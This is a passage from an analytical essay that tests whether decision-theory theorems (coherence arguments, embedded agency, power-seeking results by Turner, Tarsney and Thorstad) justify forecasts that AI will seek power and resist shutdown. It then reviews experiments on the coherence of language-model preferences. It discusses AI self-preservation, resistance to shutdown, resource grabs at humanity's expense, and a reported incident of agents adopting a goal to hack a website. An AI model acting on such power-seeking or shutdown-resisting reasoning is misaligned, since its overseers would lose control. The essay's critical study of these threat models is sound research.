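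The theorems also assume fixed preferences. Suppose someone swaps a guitar for a bicycle in January, then joins a band and pays to swap back in June. Their preferences were consistent in both months, but because those preferences changed in between, they lost money going round a circle of trades, as the pizza diner did.

Completeness and foresight both require a known list of options. A traveller choosing between two roads round a lake can't rank the ferry if she has never heard of it. Bayesian reasoning, which updates credences by the laws of probability as evidence arrives, likewise needs a full list of hypotheses. Astronomers knew long before Einstein that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way Newton's theory doesn't explain. When general relativity explained the shift, physicists counted the old observations as strong evidence for the new theory. A perfect Bayesian would have had general relativity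 on its list from the start and would already have taken Mercury into account, so discovering that the theory fitted would not have raised its credence.

Finally, the theorems assume that the agent is separate from the world and chooses among options from outside it. But a robot is part of the world it acts on, and some of its actions can damage or rewrite the program that makes its choices.

### Attempts to do without omniscience

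Hacking proposed that people should have to follow the laws of probability only as far as they know the relevant logic. Someone who hasn't worked out a particular digit of pi could have a credence of 10% that it is a 7, or of 90%, as long as their credences in the other nine digits add up to the remainder. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, relaxing the rule until someone finds a proof leaves open what to believe in the meantime.

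Their own proposal is logical induction. Imagine a stock market with one stock for every sentence in a formal language. A share pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and its price on a given day is the reasoner's credence in the sentence. A slow process of deduction publishes one theorem after another. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to choose its trades on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

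For example, suppose the reasoner always prices a share in "this digit of pi is a 7" at 30 cents, however far along the digit is. A trader could sell one share, wait for the deductive process to settle the question, and then do the same with a later digit. If one digit in ten is a 7, as mathematicians believe but haven't proved, the trader gains 20 cents a share on average, and its total gain grows without limit. So a logical inductor's prices have to approach 10 cents, unless the digits can be predicted efficiently, in which case a trader would do so and the prices would have to reflect those predictions.

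Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this standard. For any one trader, the program can find prices at which that trader doesn't buy or sell. It combines more and more traders into a "supertrader" over time, and each day it sets prices that the supertrader can't exploit.

As time goes to infinity, the credences of a reasoner that meets this criterion come to obey all the laws of probability. The reasoner also learns many patterns long before the deductive process can confirm them. Of 17 features that earlier writers had wanted in such a reasoner, the program has 12. It can't have them all, because some conflict. One of the missing five is becoming certain of a general law after seeing more and more instances of it. No computable method can do this and also have fully consistent beliefs in the limit.

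But the criterion doesn't constrain what the reasoner believes at any particular time. A logical inductor would still be one if we replaced its prices for the first trillion days with random numbers, because traders can make only a limited profit in that time. The known bounds on how quickly the program's beliefs improve are poor, and its inventors call it "ultimately impractical". Arbital's *Logical Induction (incomplete)* warns that "computable" here refers to a hypothetical computer with no fixed limit on memory or time. A shorter presentation, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), describes the results as properties of "bounded reasoners", but the time limit in the criterion applies to the traders, and the reasoner may take far longer to set its prices than they take to respond.

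Logical induction is an advance on a theory that forbids a credence of 10%, but it offers little help in forecasting what an AI system will believe next year. It is also a theory of belief, so it has no bearing on whether the system's preferences are complete or satisfy independence. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest a closer connection when they write that von Neumann and Morgenstern supported expected utility theory with a "no Dutch book" criterion. De Finetti used such a criterion in his work on probability, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not rely on one.

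### An agent inside the world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold every possible game in his head. Emmy is playing "real life". She is part of the world she is trying to change, so she is smaller than it and can't store a complete model of it. She may alter herself by accident or on purpose, and copies of her may exist.

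The best-developed theory of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives simpler programs more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI itself, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI. Several guarantees about AIXI require the true environment to be among those it considers. Emmy can't meet this requirement, so Demski and Garrabrant conclude that those guarantees don't apply to her. She may even find that her goal depends on a mistaken description of the world. For instance, a program told to preserve a species has to work out what its goal requires when biologists discover that the species is really two.

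Their most surprising example is a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Alexei would work out what each button does and take the $10. Now consider a robot that knows its own program and reasons about itself as part of the world. It spends a long time looking for a proof of this sentence, which we can call S: "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." If it finds a proof, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. It seems that the robot should never find a proof, but it does:

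1. Suppose that S has a proof. The robot will find it and take the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true, because the robot takes the $5 and gets $5.
3. The second half is true as well, since a conditional with a false "if" clause counts as true and the robot doesn't take the $10.
4. So if S has a proof, S is true. The robot's formal system can prove this, because it can follow lines 1 to 3.
5. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 states that if a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can prove S.
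6. So S has a proof, and a robot that searches for long enough will take the $5.

The robot has made no logical error, and S is true. But "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true only because the robot doesn't take the $10, so it doesn't show what would happen if the robot did. Using probabilities doesn't avoid the problem, because a robot certain that it won't take the $10 has to divide by zero to calculate its expected utility given that it does.

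Demski and Garrabrant argue that giving an agent a little uncertainty about its own actions often doesn't help either. A robot might always turn left, and believe that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It would then expect a right turn to end badly, since a damaged robot does foolish things, and it might keep turning left for that reason alone. This resembles the puck more than the block, because removing the boundary between agent and world can turn a good choice into a bad one. The example concerns one particular design, and people manage to take the $10, so it shows that the theory has a gap but not that every embedded agent will make this mistake.

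An AIXI agent that maximises reward might seize control of whatever supplies the reward. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) therefore generalise AIXI by replacing the reward with a utility function over whole histories. They prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to the utility.

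They also show what can happen without that condition. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step *t* earns 1 − 1/*t*. If the game lasts 100 steps, the best plan is to wait until the last one and earn 0.99. If it lasts 1,000 steps, the same plan earns 0.999. If the game never ends, there is no best plan, because pressing the button one step later always earns more, and an agent that waits forever earns nothing. So an endless game is not a good approximation to a very long one.

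Some of the programs AIXI considers stop making predictions partway through, and no algorithm can weed them all out. We can interpret the missing predictions as the agent's death or as ignorance about what comes next, and this choice can change what the agent does. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step. A risky action gives 2, but has a 50% chance of ending the predictions before the reward arrives. Rewards at successive steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always playing safe is worth 1. If missing predictions mean death, always taking the risk is worth only 2/3, so the agent plays safe. If they mean ignorance, and the agent assumes the lowest reward the environment ever gives, which is 1 at each step, always taking the risk is worth 4/3, so the agent takes it.

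Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory. Their agent can have almost any preferences, which makes it more like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. But it is no more like Emmy, because it is still outside its environment and still needs more computation than any machine could perform.

### Whether theory alone can find the right agent

Agent foundations, the field that works on these problems, tries to establish mathematically what an agent is and how it should reason. Its critics doubt that any amount of proof will show whether its idealisations are the right ones.

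In 2018, Ngo coined the term "realism about rationality" for the belief that a simple and powerful theory describes intelligence in general, as a simple theory in physics describes momentum. He suspected that intelligence is more like an organism's fitness in biology, a useful concept that no short equation captures. A commenter replied with a story about two groups of early astronomers. One group insists that planets move in perfect circles, and the other that nature is too messy for any rule. The first group is wrong about circles, but its successors discover that the orbits are ellipses. Ngo answered that planets are unusually easy to describe with mathematics. He argued that sociologists studying happiness, or investors trying to predict which companies will succeed, could spend years on elegant equations and learn less than people who experiment.

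Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, defends working without experiments. He says his research falls between mathematics and science, because it is about something real but its methods are almost entirely mathematical. He can't experiment on the powerful agents he is interested in, since they don't exist yet and he expects them to be deadly. He also doesn't think he lacks data. In his view, we already know the mathematics of computation and how learning algorithms work, but we don't understand what follows from them. His model is Alan Turing, who worked out in 1936 what computers can and can't do, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic one.

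A commenter on Altair's post objects that we need experiments to find out whether a mathematical framework matches anything real. A researcher who never runs one could keep proving correct theorems about the wrong thing. The commenter thinks Turing is a misleading example, because we remember the rare pieces of elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. The commenter adds that researchers can already test a theory of agency on people and existing AI models, and sees no reason to trust it about the first powerful AI if it doesn't apply to either. Another commenter answers that Galileo and Einstein also reached important concepts by pure thought, and that most experiments produce nothing useful either. The first commenter replies that those concepts lasted because experiments later confirmed them.

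The critic has the stronger argument here, although theory can be useful. Turing had a kind of evidence that agent foundations lacks. Other mathematicians had defined computation in very different ways, and all the definitions turned out to identify the same functions as computable. Altair says researchers in his field are still working out which mathematical objects to study. His claim that existing models don't show the phenomenon he cares about has also become harder to defend. Levine reports that in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face after another AI agent gave it to them. Whatever those agents lacked, researchers can compare a theory with them.

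Defenders also point out that all models idealise, and that Newtonian mechanics begins with frictionless surfaces. A theorem's premises are explicit, so we know which assumptions to check when it doesn't fit. The choice theorems fit people badly, for instance, because people's preferences change and depend on their circumstances, and a theorist can then look for a result with weaker premises. On this view, idealisations are a stage in the research, and many people in agent foundations want theories that no longer need them.

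This is a good reason to prove theorems, but a poor reason to make forecasts from them in the meantime, because knowing that a premise is false doesn't tell us how wrong the conclusion is. Suppose someone proves that a training method produces a safe AI, but the proof treats training as smooth movement through the system's possible settings. Real training moves in small jumps, and if the path runs along a ridge between two valleys, even a tiny jump could put the system in the wrong valley.

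### Carrying out the check

1. List the idealisations in the theorem and any that the argument adds.
2. For each one, find the sentence in the argument that relies on it.
3. Weaken the idealisation a little, and work out whether the conclusion changes a little or completely.
4. Restate the conclusion in its weakened form, and see whether the next step still follows.

Step 2 of the argument about AI, that a sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies, relies on several idealisations at once.

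| Idealisation | What remains of step 2 without it |
|---|---|
| Logical omniscience | The AI avoids dominated strategies that it can recognise. |
| Free computation | It looks for such strategies only when it expects to save more than the search costs. |
| Fixed preferences | It avoids losses by the standards it has at the time. |
| A known list of options | It avoids strategies that are worse than the alternatives it has thought of. |
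| A boundary between agent and world | It avoids them if it can work out what its other actions would have led to. |

The weakened premise is believable, and close to the forecast that Bales accepts, but step 3 doesn't follow from it. An AI that avoids only the large losses it can easily detect may still have many small inconsistencies, so it's possible that no single utility function fits all its choices. Calling such an AI "approximately" an expected utility maximiser rescues the argument only if someone shows that a small departure from the ideal has only a small effect on the conclusion, as Richens and Everitt did for their theorem.

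Critics can fail this check too, by listing idealisations without showing that the forecast needs them. Omohundro's chess robot doesn't have to be omniscient to resist being switched off. It only has to work out that it can't play chess once it is off, which takes very little computation. But it does have to understand that the machine about to be switched off is the one it runs on. Alexei never has to understand this about himself, because he is outside the game he plays. The prediction that an AI will protect its own existence is therefore about an agent like Emmy, not the Alexei-like agent that the choice theorems describe.

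## Finding the extra premises in a prediction of behaviour

An AI can understand that it runs on the machine someone is about to switch off and still have no reason to interfere. Whether it has a reason depends on what it wants, and the expected utility theorem shows that a utility function exists but not what is in it. Step 4 of the argument about AI is that such a system will seek resources and protect its own existence. This step needs premises that no representation theorem supplies, and the seventh check is to find them.

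In a one-line version of the argument, a superintelligent AI will satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and will therefore pursue convergent instrumental subgoals, which are things that help with a wide range of final goals, such as money or continued existence. In an online exchange, Shah split this inference into two steps. An AI whose preferences over *states of the world* satisfy the axioms will pursue such subgoals, and some further premise implies that the AI has preferences of that kind. He wrote a question mark in place of that premise. Another commenter replied that nothing was missing, because a coherence argument always specifies what the agent is coherent over. Shah answered that this specification is itself an assumption, and not an obviously true one. The disagreement was partly about wording, but Shah is right when it comes to forecasts, because a real AI system doesn't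 come with a statement of what its preferences are about.

Preferences over states of the world are not enough either. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off only if all of the following are true:

- *Its utility depends on what happens in the world.* A robot that wants only to follow its program has no reason to resist if the program lets people switch it off.
- *It has a long horizon.* A robot that cares only about its current game loses nothing if someone switches it off after checkmate.
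- *Shutdown frustrates its goal.* A robot that wants a silent room may do best by being off.
- *It has the means to act.* A robot that can't affect the switch, or the person beside it, can't resist.

If we know that a robot wants to play chess, we can check the extra premises directly, without a theorem about goals in general. But nobody knows what goals future AI systems will have, so writers usually appeal to the instrumental convergence thesis. In Bostrom's 2012 version, certain things would help to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that the argument needs an account of what promoting a goal means, such as making success more probable.

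### Counting goals in a small case

Suppose a robot must go through one of two doors. Behind the left door, someone switches it off for good. Behind the right door are three rooms, and the robot has to pick one and stay there forever. It can end up in four states. We know nothing about its goals, so we draw a utility for each state independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each state is equally likely to have the highest utility. Three of the four are behind the right door, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4.

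In this example, being off isn't the best way for the robot to achieve most of the goals we might have drawn. Nothing in the example makes the robot prefer to keep its options open.

The figure of 3/4 depends on the distribution as well as on the doors.

| What we assume about the robot's utilities | Probability that going right is optimal |
|---|---|
| All four are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. | 0.75 |
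| Being off is worth 0.9, and the three rooms are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. | 0.271 |
| The three rooms always have the same utility as each other, drawn from the same distribution as that of being off. | 0.5 |
| The robot cares only about what is directly behind each door, and the hall and being off are independent and uniform. | 0.5 |

In the second row, the designers have set the value of being off at 0.9, close to the maximum. The robot then goes right only if at least one room is worth more than 0.9, which has probability 1 − 0.9³. In the last row, the robot no longer has a long horizon, so its extra options make no difference.

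### The general theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a result that holds whatever distribution we start with. Instead of drawing utilities at random, we can take any four different ones, say 10, 5, 2 and 0, and assign them to the four states in every possible way. Of the 24 assignments, 6 give the 10 to being off and 18 give it to one of the rooms, so going right is optimal in 18.

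The proof takes any assignment of utilities that makes being off the best state and swaps the utilities of being off and of room 1. Room 1 is then the best state, so the robot should go right. Different assignments stay different after the swap, so for every assignment that favours the left door there is at least one that favours the right.

The general setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. The process has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for where each action leads. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time. If the agent discounts the future, later rewards count for less.

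The theorem that fits our robot is about agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future, so that a brief stop in the hall doesn't matter. Call a long-run pattern of behaviour a destination. Staying in one room forever is a destination, and in other environments so is circling between two states. The theorem compares two sets of destinations, A and B, under these conditions:

- A contains a copy of B, meaning that swapping some states in pairs turns every destination in B into one in A.
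- Neither set shares a state with any other destination that could be uniquely best.

Then, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements favour A over B as favour B over A. The same is true if we start from a probability distribution over reward functions.

Programmers usually represent shutdown as a single state with no way out. If the agent could instead stay forever in some other state, that state has the same structure as shutdown, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues give an example from the video game Pac-Man, in which moving left means death. Death leads to one "game over" screen, while the other directions lead to thousands of destinations. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

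Another version of the theorem covers every discount rate but requires the copies to match step by step. It doesn't apply to our robot, because the robot would enter a room one step later than it would be switched off. Turner and colleagues say that the symmetries this version requires are hard to satisfy, and that irregular chance events can also break the symmetry needed for the long-run version.

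They define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a distribution of goals. With independent uniform utilities, the hall has power 3/4, the average of the best of three draws, and being off has power 1/2. This definition does not guarantee that optimal agents seek power, though Turner conceded in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* that one of his early results was "a bit tautological", because both sides of an equation depended on the same variable. The later paper includes an environment where the action that leads to more power is less likely to be optimal. Going north leads to a state with power 3/4 and going northeast to one with power 2/3, yet northeast is optimal with probability 2/3 and north with 1/3. North gives access to one extra destination, but it is a detour for an agent that wants one of the others.

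In these theorems, "most" means most rearrangements, each weighted equally. This count is not a forecast, because some reward functions are more likely than others, and designers usually try to specify good ones. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both points and say they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. They only conjecture that optimal agents with long horizons tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

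### From optimal agents to trained ones

Real AI systems are rarely optimal, so researchers have tried to weaken the assumption of optimality. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the results to "retargetable" decision-makers, which *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes as those whose objective we can reset across a family of goals. Suppose our robot heads for its best state 80% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin to choose a door. If utilities are drawn independently from one distribution, it goes right with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7. The theorem requires only that changing the robot's goal redirects its choice, which still happens despite the robot's mistakes.

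Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár extended the results to agents that learn their own goals, according to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). Their result assumes that the goal an agent learns is compatible with the rewards it received in training.

Applying either extension to an AI system requires a premise about what training does. Turner and Tadepalli speculated that different rewards would train different goals into an agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change that person's priorities. If most rewards produced agents with much the same goals, rearranging the rewards would not redirect their choices, and the theorem would not apply. Turner has since argued that trained systems don't optimise reward. *The Veto Variable* treats this as a general warning against inferring trained systems' behaviour from what is optimal, and leaves open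 whether today's leading AI systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

### What the count leaves out

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad separates three claims that the argument about AI tends to run together:

- Power would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents will pursue power.
- A wide range of agents will pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

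Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Agents have several goals at once, so we can't infer from the usefulness of power how much of it they will pursue, or how much they will harm others to get it. The theorems of Turner and colleagues support at most a version of the second claim, about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, whereas a forecast of catastrophe depends on the third claim.

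His best objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single "off" state with a network of states in which the agent only counts sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If the network has nine states and is behind our robot's left door, then nine of the robot's twelve possible resting places are on the left. With independent utilities, going left is now optimal with probability 3/4, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour it.

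Thorstad sees two possible replies. The first is that a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states alike, but then we can't predict its behaviour by counting states and have to find out how it values them. The second is to accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, which would give designers an easy remedy for agents that resist shutdown.

The first half of this dilemma is sound, and the third row of the table above shows the same thing about the rooms. But the remedy would not work. A robot that wants to play chess won't enter Dreamland just because it contains many states. Adding states changes the proportion of imaginable goals that favour a door but not the goal of any particular robot, so the proportion is a poor guide to what a particular robot will do.

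Thorstad makes a similar point with the example of a person who can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. If we shuffle the true moral values among these actions, most of the resulting orders rank some other action above helping. We don't conclude that a reasonably decent person will probably harm her, because we know something about what decent people value. Developers likewise try to give their systems particular goals. They may fail, but we can't learn how often from a theorem that leaves out their efforts.

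Thorstad also complains that these arguments imagine an AI clever enough to overpower humanity but too crude to understand why it shouldn't. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he reports asking GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asking whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused on moral grounds. This is evidence that a language model can interpret a badly stated goal sensibly. It is weak evidence about how a more capable system would act if it had the means, because a system may give the right answer without being motivated by it, a distinction Thorstad himself draws.

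An earlier theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, is about resources. In their illustration, the universe consists of regions filled with bits. An agent gets a unit of energy by scrambling a 1, and can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose that each 1 in the region where people live is worth 1 to the agent, and each 1 elsewhere is worth 3. The agent gains 2 overall by scrambling a 1 in the human region and making a new one elsewhere, so it strips the human region. With the values reversed, it would move resources to the human region instead. As Thorstad notes, the designers choose these values in the model, and would naturally favour the human region. The theorem shows that an agent will sacrifice what it values less for what it values more, but a forecast of what happens to people also needs a premise about whether the agent will value their region less than others.

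Another philosopher, Gallow, used decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* to find out what follows if an agent's desires are selected at random. He found that such agents tend to leave less to chance and to preserve their desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also found a tendency to keep options open but doubts that it would lead an agent to disempower people, because a world with fewer agents to interact with might offer fewer options.

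*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the tendency to preserve desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because dropping a goal isn't a failure to take the means to a goal the agent has. That may be right about what rationality requires. But before it drops a goal, an agent that ranks its options by its present utility function can still expect the change to lead to outcomes it now ranks low, and this is enough to predict that it will resist the change.

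### What follows from ignorance about goals

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for a more general result than the theorems about reinforcement learning. He makes three main assumptions:

- The agent maximises expected utility, and is certain that it will go on doing so with the same utilities.
- It faces a finite series of choices and chance events, which ends in one of a finite number of outcomes, at least three.
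- Its utility function is random in a weak sense. All rearrangements of the utilities among the outcomes are equally likely, the distribution covers every possible kind of utility function, and there is zero probability that the agent values all outcomes equally.

Tarsney therefore assumes the conclusion of step 3 of the argument about AI. He mentions the claim that competition and training will eliminate agents open to sure losses, but is sceptical of it, citing Thornley and Bales.

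He measures power by the lotteries over outcomes that an agent can bring about from a given position. In the table, "range" means the whole set of these lotteries, and the agent has to choose between positions X and Y.

| How the positions compare | What an agent with a random utility function does |
|---|---|
| X offers all of Y's lotteries and more. | It is more likely to choose X than Y. |
| Y's lotteries all lie strictly inside X's range, so X allows an improvement on each of them in every direction. | It chooses X with probability 1. |
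| X offers a copy of Y's lotteries, with the outcomes relabelled, and more. | It is at least as likely to choose X as Y. |
| A relabelled copy of Y's lotteries lies strictly inside X's range. | It is more likely to choose X than Y. |

The proof of the first row has two cases. If the agent's favourite lottery is one of Y's, that lottery is also available from X, so the agent is equally likely to choose either position. If its favourite is available only from X, it chooses X. By assumption, the utility functions that produce the second case have a positive total probability, so the agent is more likely to choose X overall.

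Tarsney thinks this row covers survival, with a little idealisation. A destroyed agent cannot affect anything, so only one lottery is open to it, and a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing. When the second row applies, the agent will accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach the more powerful position, provided the risk is small enough.

Gallow had complained that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition, and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney replies that his results are tautologies only in the sense that all of mathematics is. A more serious limitation, which he acknowledges, is that the comparisons in the first two rows almost never hold exactly, because nearly every real choice closes off something.

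He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what a random agent will choose. His proof works for three or more outcomes. With four outcomes, suppose the agent must choose between the power to eliminate one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each, and the power to raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

| Agent | Expected utility of eliminating an outcome | Expected utility of raising an outcome |
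|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0. | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0. | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Agents will almost certainly eliminate an outcome if random goals are nearly always of the first kind, and raise one if they are nearly always of the second. Both cases are compatible with Tarsney's assumptions, so to make a prediction we need to know more about where the agent's goals came from.

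The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent wants, no position has a higher expected utility, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of AI systems that have a good chance of gaining such power than of systems in a world like ours, where seeking power is risky and nobody can hope to control everything.

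He claims only to have found "a non-trivial grain of truth" in the thesis that agents pursue power by default, and is unsure how much weight to give the whole argument for catastrophe, though he says even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. He hasn't argued that the goals of real systems will be anything like random, or that their power must come at our expense. He illustrates the second point with a group ordering pizza, where each person would go along with whatever toppings anyone else suggested. Everyone has absolute power over the order, and nobody loses by it.

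### Writing out the prediction

You can do this check by writing the forecast as an argument, adding premises until the conclusion follows, and then marking each premise as a theorem, a definition or an empirical claim. The example below applies the check to the forecast that a particular AI system will prevent its own shutdown, using the first of Tarsney's results.

| | Premise | Kind |
|---|---|---|
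| 1 | The system chooses as if maximising the expected utility of final outcomes. | empirical claim |
| 2 | Those outcomes include events after the time when people would shut it down. | empirical claim |
| 3 | One position gives more power than another if it offers all of the other's lotteries and more. | definition |
| 4 | Staying on gives the system more power, in this sense, than shutting down. | empirical claim |
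| 5 | The system is able to prevent the shutdown, and doing so costs it nothing. | empirical claim |
| 6 | Its utility function is random in Tarsney's sense, and it expects to keep it. | empirical claim |
| 7 | Given a choice between two positions, an expected utility maximiser with such a utility function is more likely than not to choose the one with more power. | theorem |

It follows that the system is more likely than not to prevent the shutdown. The argument fails the check if its author cites a theorem as the evidence for an empirical premise, or draws a stronger conclusion than this one. A forecast that the system will disempower humanity needs further premises about what the system would lose by resisting, whether humans would lose what it gained, and whether it would succeed.

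Premise 6 is the hardest to defend, because developers train systems towards particular goals. Someone who has evidence about a system's goals can use it in place of premise 6, and then no longer needs the theorem. Rejecting premise 6 removes this argument for expecting resistance, but it doesn't show that the system will accept shutdown, since the goals that training does produce may also be easier to achieve by staying on.

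## Testing the axioms on actual AI systems

Experiments can test the first premise of that forecast, that the system chooses as if maximising expected utility. Researchers have begun to run such experiments on language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The eighth check is to find out what the system had to do in such an experiment and which axiom, if any, a good score supports.

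### Turning an axiom into a test

To test whether a model's preferences among A, B and C are transitive, we can ask about each pair in a separate conversation and require a one-token answer. A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary before it produces one, so with some models we can read off how likely each answer is. With the rest, we have to ask the same question many times and count the answers.

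Language models often favour an option because of its position. If we always list A before B, B before C and A before C, a model that picks the first option every time will look transitive. If we swap the order within each pair, its apparent ranking reverses. Careful experimenters therefore ask every question in both orders.

We also need a rule for what counts as a violation, because a model may pick A over B on some occasions and B over A on others. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, compare three rules:

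- *Lenient:* there is a single ranking such that, in every pair, the model picks the higher-ranked option at least half the time.
- *Strict:* the same, but at least 90% of the time.
- *Mixed:* the model chooses as if it drew a ranking at random each time, with fixed probabilities for the different rankings.

Suppose a model picks A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and A over C only 40% of the time. It fails the lenient rule because its majority choices form a cycle. But it passes the mixed rule, because the same percentages would result from using the ranking ABC 40% of the time and the rankings BCA, CAB and CBA 20% of the time each. Another model might always pick A over B, always pick B over C, and pick A over C half the time. It passes the lenient rule but fails the mixed one, because every ranking it used would have to put A above B and B above C, and it would then always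 pick A over C.

The number of options also affects how easily a model can pass a transitivity test by chance. With three options there are eight possible patterns of majority choices, and six of them are transitive, so a model that chose at random would pass 75% of the time. With seven options there are 21 pairs and more than two million patterns, and only about one in 416 is transitive, so a high pass rate is impressive with seven options but not with three.

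### Whether larger models are more coherent

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, reports the experiment most favourable to the argument about AI. They asked language models to choose between pairs of described outcomes and fitted utilities to the answers. They also examined whether a lottery's utility matched the average utility of its outcomes, what exchange rates between goods the models' choices implied, and how the models ranked outcomes involving power or changes to their own values. They concluded that language models have coherent values that emerge in training and do not merely reflect biases in the training data.

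According to Andrews, they mainly found that larger models are more coherent and largely satisfy the expected utility axioms, but sometimes have unappealing goals. If this holds up, it supports a premise the argument about AI needs, that capability and coherence go together. But Andrews also cites a 2026 stress test in which Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar found a lot of remaining incoherence, and he considers the strength of the original finding contested. Other critics doubt that rational choice theory suits language models at all.

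How an experimenter handles repeated answers can decide a dispute like this. Many studies average a model's answers over different wordings and orders before looking for a ranking, and Wasson and colleagues show that the average can have a structure that no separate set of answers has. The invented figures below illustrate how this can happen.

| Choice | Options listed in one order | Options listed in the other order | Average |
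|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| B over C | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| A over C | 10% | 100% | 55% |

In the first order, the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the second, it prefers A to C, C to B, and B to A. Both sets of preferences are cyclic, but their average ranks A first, B second and C third.

### Ranking moral wrongs

Wasson and colleagues looked for this effect in moral judgements. They described two wrongs in a sentence each and asked models which was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles: care for people's bodies, care for their feelings, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Using descriptions from an existing collection, they made six versions of each of the 21 pairs of principles, from the most severe wrongs to the mildest, and asked every question in both orders. This gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each of five models, or 60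 sets in all.

Of the 60 sets, 36 passed the lenient rule, 13 the mixed rule and 8 the strict rule. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets passing the lenient rule and 6 the strict one. Nine of DeepSeek V3.2's sets passed the lenient rule but none passed the strict one, so its choices usually followed a ranking, but only weakly.

The 36 passes are far more than coin tosses would produce. But swapping the order of the two wrongs changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. Grok, for example, ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs in the original order and as the second least bad after the swap. A model may reasonably rank the principles differently for severe and mild wrongs, since these are different options, but it is much harder to see why the order of two sentences should matter morally.

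When Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models passed both the lenient and the mixed rules. All four ranked physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, as most people do. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the mixed rule on average although none of its separate sets did. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, each model's average ranking matched none of the rankings from its separate sets. Reporting only the averages would have made the four models seem to share much the same stable moral outlook.

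Wasson and colleagues switched off reasoning and read the probabilities of the model's first token, so their results don't show whether a model that reasoned first would be more consistent. They also relied on people's judgments of which principle each wrong violated and how severe the wrong was. Those judgments affect the rankings but not the test of transitivity.

### Choosing between investments

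Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, reached a more favourable conclusion by testing financial choices. They asked twelve models to choose between portfolios described by two numbers, such as an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% (a measure of how widely the return varies). They read the underlying scores of the seven models whose inner workings are public, and repeated most questions to the five commercial models 20 to 50 times.

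Every model preferred a portfolio with a higher return and less risk to one with a lower return and more risk. Transitivity was also high. Buchanan and Foster counted only trios in which a model chose A over B and B over C, so that its choice between A and C could confirm or break the ranking. Random choices would score 0.5. They state that the lowest score was 0.957, but their results list 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

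| Model | Transitivity | Equal treatment of identical portfolios | Stable odds when a worse option is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
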